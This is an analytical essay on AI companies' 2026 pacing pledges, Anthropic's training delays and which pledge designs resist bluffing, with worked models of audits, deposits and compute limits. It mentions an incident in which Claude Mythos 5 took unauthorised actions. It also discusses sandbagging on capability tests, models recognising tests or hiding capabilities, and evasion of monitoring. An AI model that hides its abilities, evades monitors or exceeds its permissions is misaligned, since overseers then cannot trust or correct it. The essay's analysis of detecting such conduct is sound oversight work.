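| Altman's and Musk's replies | Endorsements without a commitment | No |
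| White House accord | Voluntary promises, with a vague mention of law | No |
| Amodei's five principles | Request for law | Yes, if enacted |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | Unconditional, but an experiment | Slightly |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Unconditional; longer if Anthropic is not satisfied | Slightly |

Anthropic made the less demanding promises on its own and left the more demanding ones to agreements and laws. A sincere company that feared falling behind would do that, but so would one that wanted credit for caution without giving up much.

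Another promise in the second essay does not depend on what rivals do. Amodei wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Only Anthropic can say when it believes this, so a rival can't use the promise to predict what Anthropic will do.

### Whether the leader gains when everyone slows down

Amodei acknowledged in September that critics had accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. The last charge reflects a suspicion that a leading company would keep its lead if everybody slowed down together, and that the public would also credit it with being responsible.

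Amodei's arguments give the suspicion some support. He wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In November he added that Anthropic's "Race to the Top" strategy of setting an example for the industry works better if Anthropic is the leading company. He admitted that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence so that it can lead the race on safety, and that it draws others into both races.

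But a leader doesn't always gain from a common slowdown. Suppose one lab is two months ahead of another, measured in months of progress at their present speed. If AI then doubles the leader's pace but not the follower's, the leader makes twelve months of progress in the next six months while the follower makes six, and the lead grows from two months to eight. A limit that held both labs to their present speed would keep the lead at two months.

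If the follower were the one speeding up, perhaps by copying the leader's methods, the same limit would instead protect the leader's position. Without it, the follower might make nine months of progress in six months while the leader made six, and end up one month ahead.

The charge against Anthropic therefore depends on whether its lead was growing or shrinking. In October METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That suggests Anthropic had something to lose from a speed limit. But it doesn't show that Anthropic's lead was growing, because METR did not measure whether OpenAI and Google had sped up just as much, and Amodei wrote that the acceleration was happening across the industry.

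Amodei's proposed waiting period would also do the most harm to companies whose newest models do a large share of their research, and would have little effect on those that still rely on people. If Anthropic relies on its models for research more than its rivals rely on theirs, it has asked for a law that would hurt it more than them. Rivals would need to see Anthropic's internal records to know whether it does.

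### What the warning has cost Anthropic

Whether the six-week delay counts as a costly signal depends partly on how much it hurts Anthropic. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a much lower figure. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, models how AI might develop. Its median estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep working with existing models while pretraining is delayed, so most of the research continues.

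Customers may have to wait six weeks longer for the next Claude model, and Anthropic may lose sales to a competitor in that time. But a rival government worried about how soon Anthropic will have dangerous AI has gained only a few days. The delay is some evidence that Anthropic will accept lower revenue for safety, but weak evidence that it has slowed its approach to AGI.

In the same model, the 14-day waiting period has a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these figures are all medians of wide ranges.

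Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, ABC News reported. If they had fallen by as much, Amodei's defenders could have pointed to the lost market value as a cost of his honesty. But the rise is weak evidence against him. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and investors may have been reacting to other news or may have thought that a safer company was a better investment.

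Readers of the website LessWrong disagreed about the delay as soon as it became public. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one asked whether it was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and be moving its computing power to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another answered that a fake pause announced so publicly would be egregious enough for someone to blow the whistle. A third worried that the six weeks would end at about the time the new Congress took its seats, when a show of restraint might already have served its purpose.

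The first of these explanations is the most troublesome, because it requires no lie. Anthropic could have had good safety reasons for a delay that happened to suit its schedule. To rule this out, an outsider would need to know when Anthropic originally planned to start pretraining and how it used the computers that the delay freed.

Other steps are harder to explain as scheduling. A commenter on the same post noted that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety work. Anthropic had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic was the second leading lab to reveal such a pause. The incidents gave Anthropic a reason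 to pause that was unrelated to influencing rivals, and it did so without waiting for rivals to pause too.

January will provide a better test of whether Anthropic was bluffing, because Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Outsiders will learn little if it resumes on schedule, since an honest company might have finished its safety work in time. A longer delay while a competitor releases a stronger model would be better evidence of sincerity, because a bluffing company would be unlikely to accept falling behind.

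### Which of its claims outsiders can check

Amodei's September essay claims that AI has been speeding up its own development, and it also makes a forecast, which is harder to test. For a review in October, METR's staff saw internal data and interviewed employees, and they believed that much of the acceleration came from AI.

METR's review is better evidence that Anthropic has sped up than that the change was as large as Amodei claimed. METR compared Anthropic's speed with a year earlier, whereas Amodei described a drastic change since the summer, "driven primarily" by AI. Anthropic also invited METR in, and its redactions limit what readers can check. Still, the review makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the acceleration to frighten others, because a company doing that would have been unwise to let METR look.

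The forecast about a swarm taking over the internet is much harder to check. If nothing has happened by September 2027, Amodei may have exaggerated, or labs may have improved their safeguards because of warnings like his.

Amodei acknowledged a limit to Anthropic's own reporting. The company's published safety documents already run to hundreds of pages, but he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He proposed embedded evaluators as the remedy, and by November Anthropic had begun working with them.

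### Whether Anthropic really bound itself first

Anthropic let evaluators in before any rival had to, which is the best evidence that it accepts constraints before its rivals do. About two weeks after the essay, the White House accord recommended similar steps to the whole industry, though this doesn't show Anthropic's example was the cause.

Earlier in the year, however, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic had dropped its original commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. GovAI describes the main justification as a collective action problem, since the risk depends on what every frontier developer does and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed alone. According to Semafor, one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". A board member described the new policy as more flexible than being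 tied to the mast.

Anthropic has already released itself from one promise to pause, citing competition as a reason. A rival should expect it to reconsider the 14-day waiting period under similar pressure, especially since Amodei called it an experiment. There is less reason to doubt the six-week delay, because it had already begun when he announced it. More broadly, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

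Good behaviour now may also be weak evidence of good behaviour later, because a lab that planned to cheat only once, at the end, would act like an honest lab until then. Another LessWrong commenter didn't expect Amodei to fake a pause yet, because he would throw away Anthropic's reputation for very little gain, but made an exception for the last few months before superintelligence. The threat of retaliation in the repeated RAND model weakens near the end for the same reason.

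On this evidence, Anthropic has backed its warning with action, but it has sacrificed too little to show that it would give up a lead. Its actions are consistent with a company that sincerely fears the technology and also wants to stay ahead. A rival deciding whether to slow down does not need to know Anthropic's motive if it can find out whether Anthropic has actually slowed.

### Promising to pause or pausing first

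In November the debate shifted from what the labs had said to what they should do. The blogger Scott Alexander argued against a position he called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Its supporters hold that a company that takes the danger seriously must stop regardless of what its competitors do, and that its employees should quit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises the case against SURA.

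Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He thinks it will probably not happen, so the world should also prepare for Plan C, in which AI development continues and the outcome depends on how careful the leading companies are. He argues that Plan C gets worse if the most careful companies stop and their most careful staff leave. In a later reply, quoted in Ben Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander said his second choice was a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves.

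The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thought that Alexander had chosen a weak version of a unilateral pause to attack. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which one company stops its capability research, invites others to follow and resumes if they don't. The company keeps its staff by moving them to alignment and product work. It also defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is easier than negotiating a definition that fits every company.

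Irving denies that a conditional promise is strictly easier to get from a company than a commitment to pause first, although many people assume it is, because the company risks nothing until others act. A company that pauses first only has to decide about itself, but the board of a lab that promises to stop if three rivals stop must decide whether a rival that has cancelled one training run has "stopped", whether a second is hiding work, and whether the third would follow if the others did. Irving argues that companies don't tend to act on such ambiguous evidence, much of which depends on reasoning about what other players will do.

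His argument explains why conditional promises so often go unused. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause required similar judgments about a rival, and OpenAI is not known to have applied it. But pausing first only postpones the difficult judgment, because when the trial period ends, the board must still decide whether others have followed, using much the same kind of evidence. It will at least have seen how they responded to a real pause, instead of having to predict their response to a hypothetical one.

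### The rival's claim to have paused

Irving's plan removes one reason to bluff. A rival can't make the first company stop by claiming to be close to AGI, since the company has already stopped for its own reasons. But a rival has a strong reason to claim that it has paused too, so that the first company stays paused.

Suppose lab A pauses for three months and will stay paused for nine more if it thinks its only rival is at least 50% likely to have paused too. A thinks 40% of labs in the rival's position would really pause, and 60% would announce a pause but keep working. If A has only the rival's announcement to go on, its estimate stays at 40%, because both kinds of lab would make the same announcement. A then resumes work after three months, even if the rival really has paused.

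Now suppose that inspectors would catch half of the labs that were pretending. After a clean inspection, A's estimate rises to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.57,

so A stays paused. An honest pause can now last a year. But in about 43% of the cases where A stays paused, the rival is cheating and gains twelve months instead of three. The promise to resume limits A's loss only if A can tell that nobody has followed.

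A rival may not even need to lie. Irving would accept either a pause on frontier training runs alone or a stricter one that also covers small experiments aimed at improving capabilities. If Lifland's model is right that a six-week halt in pretraining delays progress by only days when research continues, a rival could announce the looser kind of pause, keep to it, and lose very little. Letting each company define its own pause makes it easier for one to go first, but it also allows the others to follow in name only.

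The first company's pause is open to the same doubt. A lab could announce that it has stopped capability work, wait for others to stop, and continue the work while calling it product development. Irving's suggestion that staff move to product work makes a pause cheaper, because the company can keep earning money, but that also gives rivals less reason to take the pause as proof of sincerity.

Alexander has also considered the risk of cheating, mainly by China. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, includes a dialogue in which a supporter of a mutual pause concedes that China might agree and then secretly defect. That possibility weakens a mutual pause as much as a unilateral one, but a company that pauses alone bears the first loss, because it gives its rivals some time even if they never pretend to follow.

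The AI Futures Project thinks that loss is worth accepting. Lifland wants American AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, before the two countries try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. As a signal, a full halt would sacrifice much more than Anthropic's delay, because research would stop along with training.

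The last stage of this plan brings back the incentives that the pause removed. To go as slowly as possible without losing, the United States must know how close China is. China could make the United States hurry by overstating Chinese progress, or go too slowly by concealing it. A Chinese company that exaggerated only to impress its own investors could speed up both countries.

Plan C has a similar weakness. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes it as a plan in which careful companies build a lead, pause together when AI is about to become really dangerous, and release a safe system just before less careful rivals catch up. Suppose they have a six-month lead and intend to spend all of it on safety. If a rival convinces them that it is only six weeks behind, they will release their system four and a half months early. If the rival hides its progress, it may finish before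 they release anything.

Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C for a broader reason, though he claims only medium confidence. He thinks it is in practice the same as openly nationalistic calls to win the race, because people making either case say that they are the good side and must therefore accelerate. He argues against Alexander using a distinction Alexander once drew between good arguments, which are "asymmetric weapons" that work better for people who are right, and violence and rhetoric, which work equally well for anyone.

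A lab's claim that it is careful, and should therefore stay ahead, is a symmetric weapon in this sense, because a careless lab that wanted its rivals to stand aside would make the same claim.

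## Which pledge designs resist bluffing

A pledge can make bluffing less useful by depending on something harder to fake than a lab's own claims, or by changing what a lab gains when others believe it. Its terms have to account for both overstating and concealing, because a term that discourages overstating can reward concealing.

### Test scores that a lab can lower on purpose

OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause depended on a forecast that nobody could check at the time, and a test score seems firmer. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of 0.25 has a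 loss of about 1.39, and a better model has a lower loss. Labs would promise not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also worried that such a limit would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models.

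A pledge tied to the pace of progress might come into force under one measure of progress but not another. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, METR estimated that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, but measures of capability showed no comparable acceleration.

Kaplan also objects that a lab could bluff by making its loss look worse without weakening the model, so it would give up almost nothing by evading the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A very capable model could surely manage without the letter Z. If it gave every Z a probability of zero, its loss would be infinite, and no limit would stop it. Auditors would notice that trick, but a lab could also train on data that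 raises the loss more subtly, or change how the model splits text into fragments.

All these tricks make a model look weaker. To make one look stronger, a lab would need to show a low loss, which it could hardly fake on fresh text chosen by an outsider. Loss is therefore better evidence under a stop-and-assist clause, where the lab wants to impress, than under a limit, where it wants to look harmless. Ordinary capability tests have the same weakness, since a strong model can fail hard new problems that a weak model couldn't solve.

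Deliberate underperformance of this kind is called sandbagging. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, then train the model further themselves to bring out abilities the lab has hidden. Auditors could also compare a model's test scores with the work the lab gives it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among its criticisms of Anthropic that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. If a lab relied on a model that much but the model failed a basic research test, an auditor should suspect the test result.

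Sometimes a lab may not know how capable its own models are. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that its models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. A lab could then sincerely report a score that its model had deliberately lowered, and a penalty for lying would not help. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

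Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several, alongside the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up the lab's research. A lab that wanted to seem further from AGI would have to distort all of these consistently, which is harder than distorting one. But if any single measure could trigger a pause, an honest lab would also face more false alarms.

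### Limits on computing power

Chips are easier to detect than AI abilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so governments could look for them through supply chains, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. The treaty would forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

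Kaplan's December article makes computing power look like a poorer guide to how close a lab is to AGI. He wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and outside estimates of their training compute were typically too high.

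A rival that overestimates the scale of Anthropic's training may respond to a threat that doesn't exist. Or it may conclude that every frontier model needs that much computing power, and ignore a smaller lab that is closer to AGI than one would expect from its chips. Fixed limits on computing power also weaken as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the rate Anthropic's safety policy uses as an example of a normal year, a run of 10²⁶ operations in two years' time would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁶ today.

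In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because clusters too small to monitor might soon be dangerous. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covered most of its models, but not necessarily the strongest. Scher and colleagues had anticipated the problem, and their treaty would also restrict research on algorithms. But checking whether researchers were working on a forbidden idea would be harder for inspectors than counting chips.

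A trigger based on chips also does little to stop labs from overstating their progress, since a rich lab that is far from AGI can buy as many chips as one that is close.

### Limits on what a lab does

Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because labs need it to test new algorithms. A pledge can therefore limit the share of its computing power that a lab uses to make AI more capable, whatever the size of any single training run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how to check such a limit. In its example, capabilities research uses 66% of a company's computing power without a slowdown and 20% with one, while the share used to serve customers rises to 51%.

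Each company would log every hour of chip use, with the person responsible, the model, and the code or data involved. It would sort the work into categories and publish each category's share, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 projects it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. It would choose these projects at random, in proportion to the computing power they used, so that it couldn't hide one huge forbidden project among hundreds of small harmless ones. An auditor would verify the report.

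Auditors can probably detect large-scale mislabelling by checking a small sample of projects. If a lab had mislabelled 10% of this computing power, the chance that a sample of 30 projects included at least one mislabelled project would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If auditors recognised a mislabelled project only half the time, they would still have about a 79% chance of finding one. But if the lab had mislabelled only 2%, their chance would be 45%, even if they recognised every case.

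Under this kind of pledge, a lab gains nothing by boasting about AGI, since the limit depends on how it uses its chips, but it still benefits from hiding work. Dean and Larsen are most worried about labs that use computing power outside the logs or label capabilities research as something else. They think their basic method could not verify a slowdown under strong pressure to cheat, though extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a lab's computing power, a lab with a limit of 20% could actually be using 26%, which is still far below 66%.

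How easily a lab can relabel capabilities work depends on how that work is defined. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss useful capabilities research. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, which nobody could evade by renaming a project. They reject it because companies would have no reason to move their chips to safety work or to customers. Their narrower definition leaves some room to disguise capabilities work, particularly in product development and in safety research that also makes models stronger.

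### How often someone has to check

Random checks can deter false reports without examining every one. Let G be what a lab gains from a false report if nobody detects it. If auditors do detect it, the lab loses that gain and also pays a penalty F. They audit a share a of reports, and an audit exposes a false one with probability d. The lab's expected gain from lying is then

(1 − ad)G − adF.

Lying stops being profitable when this is zero or less, which means

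a ≥ G / ((G + F)d).

If G is 10, F is 40 and d is 0.5, auditors must check at least 10 / (50 × 0.5), or 40%, of reports. The table shows how quickly this minimum changes.

| Situation | G | F | d | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 40% |
| More skilled auditors | 10 | 40 | 0.8 | 25% |
| Larger prize | 30 | 40 | 0.5 | 86% |
| Prize close to AGI | 100 | 40 | 0.5 | 143%, which is impossible |
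| Same prize, larger penalty | 100 | 400 | 0.5 | 40% |

A pledge that deters lying while AGI is far off can therefore fail as AGI gets closer, unless penalties grow with the prize or auditors get better. The temptation to cheat would also grow over the course of a long pause. Larsen and colleagues warn that almost every plan for slowing AI builds up an "overhang" of unused discoveries or computing power, which a lab could exploit quickly if it broke the agreement.

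The formula assumes that detection cancels the gain. This is roughly true of overstating, because a rival that stopped because of a false claim can start again, though it has lost some time. It is less true of concealing, because a lab that secretly trained a better model still knows how to build it after being caught. If the lab keeps the whole gain, the audit rate must be at least G / (Fd), which raises the required rate in the original example from 40% to 50%.

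Audits can also harm honest labs. If audits wrongly failed 5% of the honest reports they checked, an honest lab would still expect to lose 0.4 × 0.05 × 40 = 0.8 per report. Heavier penalties increase this loss, and a cautious lab might refuse to join.

### When admitting progress brings a pause

A pledge can discourage overstating by requiring the lab that triggers it to pause too. Suppose a lagging lab gains 10 when its rival stops, because it can catch up. If it also has to pause, it can't catch up, so it gains nothing from a false claim and loses whatever it would have gained by continuing. In the earlier example, a lab with no promising training run planned lost only 3 by pausing, but this loss is enough to deter the bluff. A lab that expected to lose the race might still want everyone to stop.

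A lab on the verge of AGI would lose 14 from the same pause, so the rule gives it a strong reason to hide its progress. An honest lab would have to pause while a secretive one carried on. If inspectors could still impose the pause on a secretive lab they caught, with the same penalty of 40 and the same quality of audit, they would have to check at least 14 / (54 × 0.5), or 52%, of reports to deter concealment.

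Making rivals pause at the same time helps, because a lab that admits its progress then doesn't fall behind them. If this reduced the lab's loss from being candid from 14 to 4, the necessary audit rate would drop to 18%. A drafter could reduce the loss further by letting the first lab to report keep selling its existing models, or by exempting it from penalties for reporting late. Both concessions would also reduce what a lab loses by making a false claim, so they should depend on an inspection.

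Anthropic retreated from its original promise to pause, which Amodei defended as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz. If a company can rewrite its pledge after learning that it has met the trigger, it can avoid the consequences of reporting it honestly. Rivals should therefore ask for a notice period longer than a typical audit cycle, so that a lab can't withdraw on the day an inspector finds something.

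### Inspection before help

Under a stop-and-assist clause, a project that asks for help could have to undergo an inspection first. Suppose the inspection is the imperfect test from earlier, which 90% of labs close to AGI pass and 20% of other labs pass, and that any inspected lab loses 3 in staff time and exposed secrets. If passing is worth 10, a close lab expects 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 and a distant one expects 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1, so only the close lab applies, even without a fine for failing.

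More generous help can make bluffing worthwhile. If passing were worth 20, a lab far from AGI would expect to gain 1 by applying, so the inspectors would have to become stricter or charge for failed applications. The helper could also give its aid in stages, stopping its most similar project first and lending staff or computing power only after further checks. A distant lab that wrongly passed the first inspection would then gain little before the second one caught it.

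None of this affects a leading lab that prefers to finish alone, because it won't apply for help. Inspection on request therefore has to be combined with some duty to report.

### Gradual responses and repeated tests

A single threshold makes small bluffs very valuable. If a rival stops entirely when it thinks a lab has at least a 0.5 probability of reaching AGI within two years, a bluff that raises the rival's estimate from 0.49 to 0.51 can gain the lab the full 10 that a complete stop is worth. If the rival scales back its work in proportion to its estimate, the same bluff gains the lab only 0.2.

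A proportional response also removes the advantage a lab gets from designing its own test. If a rival starts with an estimate of 0.3, its estimates after any honest test must still average 0.3, so the lab expects 10 × 0.3 = 3 whether the test is easy or hard. With a threshold of 0.5, the lab could have doubled that to 6 by choosing an easy test. The same argument applies to a lab that wants to look far from AGI, so this is one of the few terms that work against both bluffs. It doesn't stop labs from lying, however, and auditors would find it harder to confirm that a company had cut its research by 30% than that it had stopped entirely.

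Expiry dates limit the damage from mistakes. A rival that stops for six months loses much less to a false claim than one that stops for good, and it can demand another test before renewing the pledge. With the same inspection as before, a lab that had to pass two out of three independent tests would do so 97% of the time if it was close to AGI and 10% if it wasn't. The rival must see all three results, including any failures.

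The tests also have to differ, because if the same trick fooled the inspectors three times, three passes would be no better evidence than one. Retesting can catch a lab that really was far from AGI in January and close by June, but a lab that knows the date can postpone its best training run until the inspectors have left. Surprise tests make this harder, though they also disrupt honest labs.

### Money that a lab stands to lose

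A penalty doesn't deter a lab that can refuse to pay it. Labs could deposit money with a third party in advance, and any lab that an auditor caught in a false report would lose its deposit. This would make the penalty F certain once a lab is caught, but it wouldn't make false reports easier to catch.

A deposit could also work like Grossman's guarantee: a lab that claims to be close to AGI would lose its deposit D if it didn't get there within two years. A lab that honestly puts its chance of succeeding in that time at 0.6 expects to lose 0.4D, and one that puts it at 0.3 expects to lose 0.7D. If persuading the rival is worth 10 to either lab, any deposit between about 14.3 and 25 makes the claim worthwhile for the first lab but not for the second. However, the first lab still has a 40% chance of losing its deposit, even though its claim was honest.

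A lab that says it won't reach AGI within two years could put down a deposit that it would lose if it did. This would work badly against concealment, because a company that had built AGI might be so valuable that it would hardly miss the money, and nobody would know to collect until it announced its success. A deposit tied to logs and inspections is more useful because the lab can lose it before it finishes building AGI.

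### Disclosure and participation that depend on others

Pachocki disclosed OpenAI's loss alongside his proposal. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), he acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve "in kind" twelve days later. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the curve included three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and the last was well ahead of Anthropic's best public model.

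Neither company had made its disclosure conditional on the other's. OpenAI went first and risked Anthropic saying nothing. A formal exchange could remove that risk if each lab gave its data to an intermediary that released both sets or neither. This follows the model of conditional disclosure in which agents can read each other's commitments. It would make candour less of a disadvantage, because a lab that revealed its progress would learn as much as it gave away.

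Exchanging loss curves protects against bluffing only if somebody checks the data. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text, so outsiders can't compare their curves point by point, and either company could have left out a model. Even if both labs submit honest figures, they might learn that they are nearly level and race harder. To avoid this, an intermediary could collect the figures and release only what the pledge requires, such as whether both labs are below an agreed limit.

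A pledge that starts once enough developers join gives a lab no reason to exaggerate its progress towards AGI, as long as claimed progress doesn't affect when the pledge begins. But a member could still keep working in secret, as in the earlier example of five labs. The number of members also doesn't show whether the important developers have joined. Six minor developers could satisfy a minimum of six while the leader stayed out, so the condition for starting the pledge should name the leading labs or require a minimum share of the industry's computing power.

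### Four versions of Coordinated Pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked through several of these choices in their 2023 paper *Coordinated Pausing*. Under their proposal, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops training and deploying that model and similar ones. Other developers then do the same, and everyone resumes only after meeting safety thresholds. The trigger is dangerous capabilities rather than closeness to AGI, but the incentives carry over because a lab that honestly reports reaching the trigger still has to stop its own work.

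Alaga and Schuett do not specify what counts as failing or which models are "similar". A lab could exploit this by declaring a danger in a type of model that its rivals depend on but it does not. They describe four versions of the scheme, and the table compares how well each might resist bluffing.

| Version | A lab reports a danger that isn't there | A lab hides a danger that is |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing under public pressure | Others can ignore it, but may face pressure to stop | Easy, since nobody has to look |
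| Developers agree to pause under set conditions | A contract can require evidence and impose liability | Still easy if each lab tests its own models |
| One auditor tests several developers' models | Hard, because the auditor decides | Harder, if the auditor can detect sandbagging |
| The law requires tests and pauses | Hard if a regulator confirms the result | Riskier, because of fines, but easy if labs test themselves |

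The single auditor, rather than the lab, runs the tests and announces the results. Alaga and Schuett suggest that each developer's contract could give the auditor the right to notify all the other developers when a model fails. A law can bind developers that refuse to sign any agreement and can impose larger penalties, so the strongest arrangement would combine a legal duty to pause with tests run by an independent body.

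Competing companies have since accepted part of the single-auditor idea by letting the same outsider in. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. The pilot did not require anyone to pause, however, and a lab might have been less willing to take part if it expected a bad result to halt its research.

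### What embedded evaluators can find out

Anthropic went further in October when it embedded a six-person team of evaluators from METR. The team received company hardware, office space, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

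METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, shows why access matters. The review began under older terms, so the reviewers had read only Anthropic's internal risk report and could not investigate inside the company. They tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

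The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rival that had relied on the public version would have trusted Anthropic's safeguards too much, whether or not anyone at Anthropic meant to mislead. If a pledge lets a lab resume work once its monitoring is good enough, somebody outside the company needs to see the unflattering examples. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing.

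METR's later assessment of AI's contribution to Anthropic's research shows that even much greater access can leave a question unsettled. METR reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain how to combine it. In the audit formula, d would be fairly high for a question such as whether a lab ran a forbidden training job, and a good deal lower for whether it is two years from AGI.

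Under the terms of that assessment, Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could say that material had been redacted and whether an important finding depended on it. A lab under these terms can't pretend to have no evidence, the excuse that protects silent labs in Dye's theory of disclosure.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders are ready to verify much. She thinks the science isn't yet good enough for the auditing people talk about, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. A model may do well on alignment tests only because its training taught it to. Her argument weakens pledges that depend on safety or closeness to AGI more than pledges about chip use, where auditors at least know what to count.

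### Panels and whistleblowers

Expert panels suit questions of definition, such as whether a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on in 2025 guarded only against overstating. A better panel could also guard against concealment by opening inquiries itself or at a rival's request. The rival would pay a fee, refunded if its suspicion proved reasonable, because competitors might otherwise use inquiries to harass each other.

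A panel that meets occasionally will depend on others for its facts. Embedded evaluators and employees could supply some of them. *Coordinated Pausing* suggests that staff who learn that their company has skipped a required test could tell an ethics board, an internal audit team or a regulator. If the aim is to reassure rivals, the report has to reach somebody outside the company, because internal boards answer to the people who may be hiding something.

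Whistleblowing works better when more people know the secret. If 50 people know about a forbidden project and each has an independent 3% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 78%. If only 10 know, it is about 26%. When G is 10 and F is 40, a total detection probability of 20% is enough to deter cheating, so the smaller group would suffice. When G is 100, the probability has to reach 71%, which only the larger group provides.

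Real employees don't decide independently whether to speak up, since fear or loyalty can silence a whole team. Legal protection and rewards can make everyone more willing to speak. These measures will help less if AI systems take over more of the research, because fewer people will know what a lab is doing. Whistleblowers can also expose secret work more easily than an exaggerated forecast, unless somebody has seen internal estimates that contradict it.

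### Antitrust law, trade secrets and friendly evaluators

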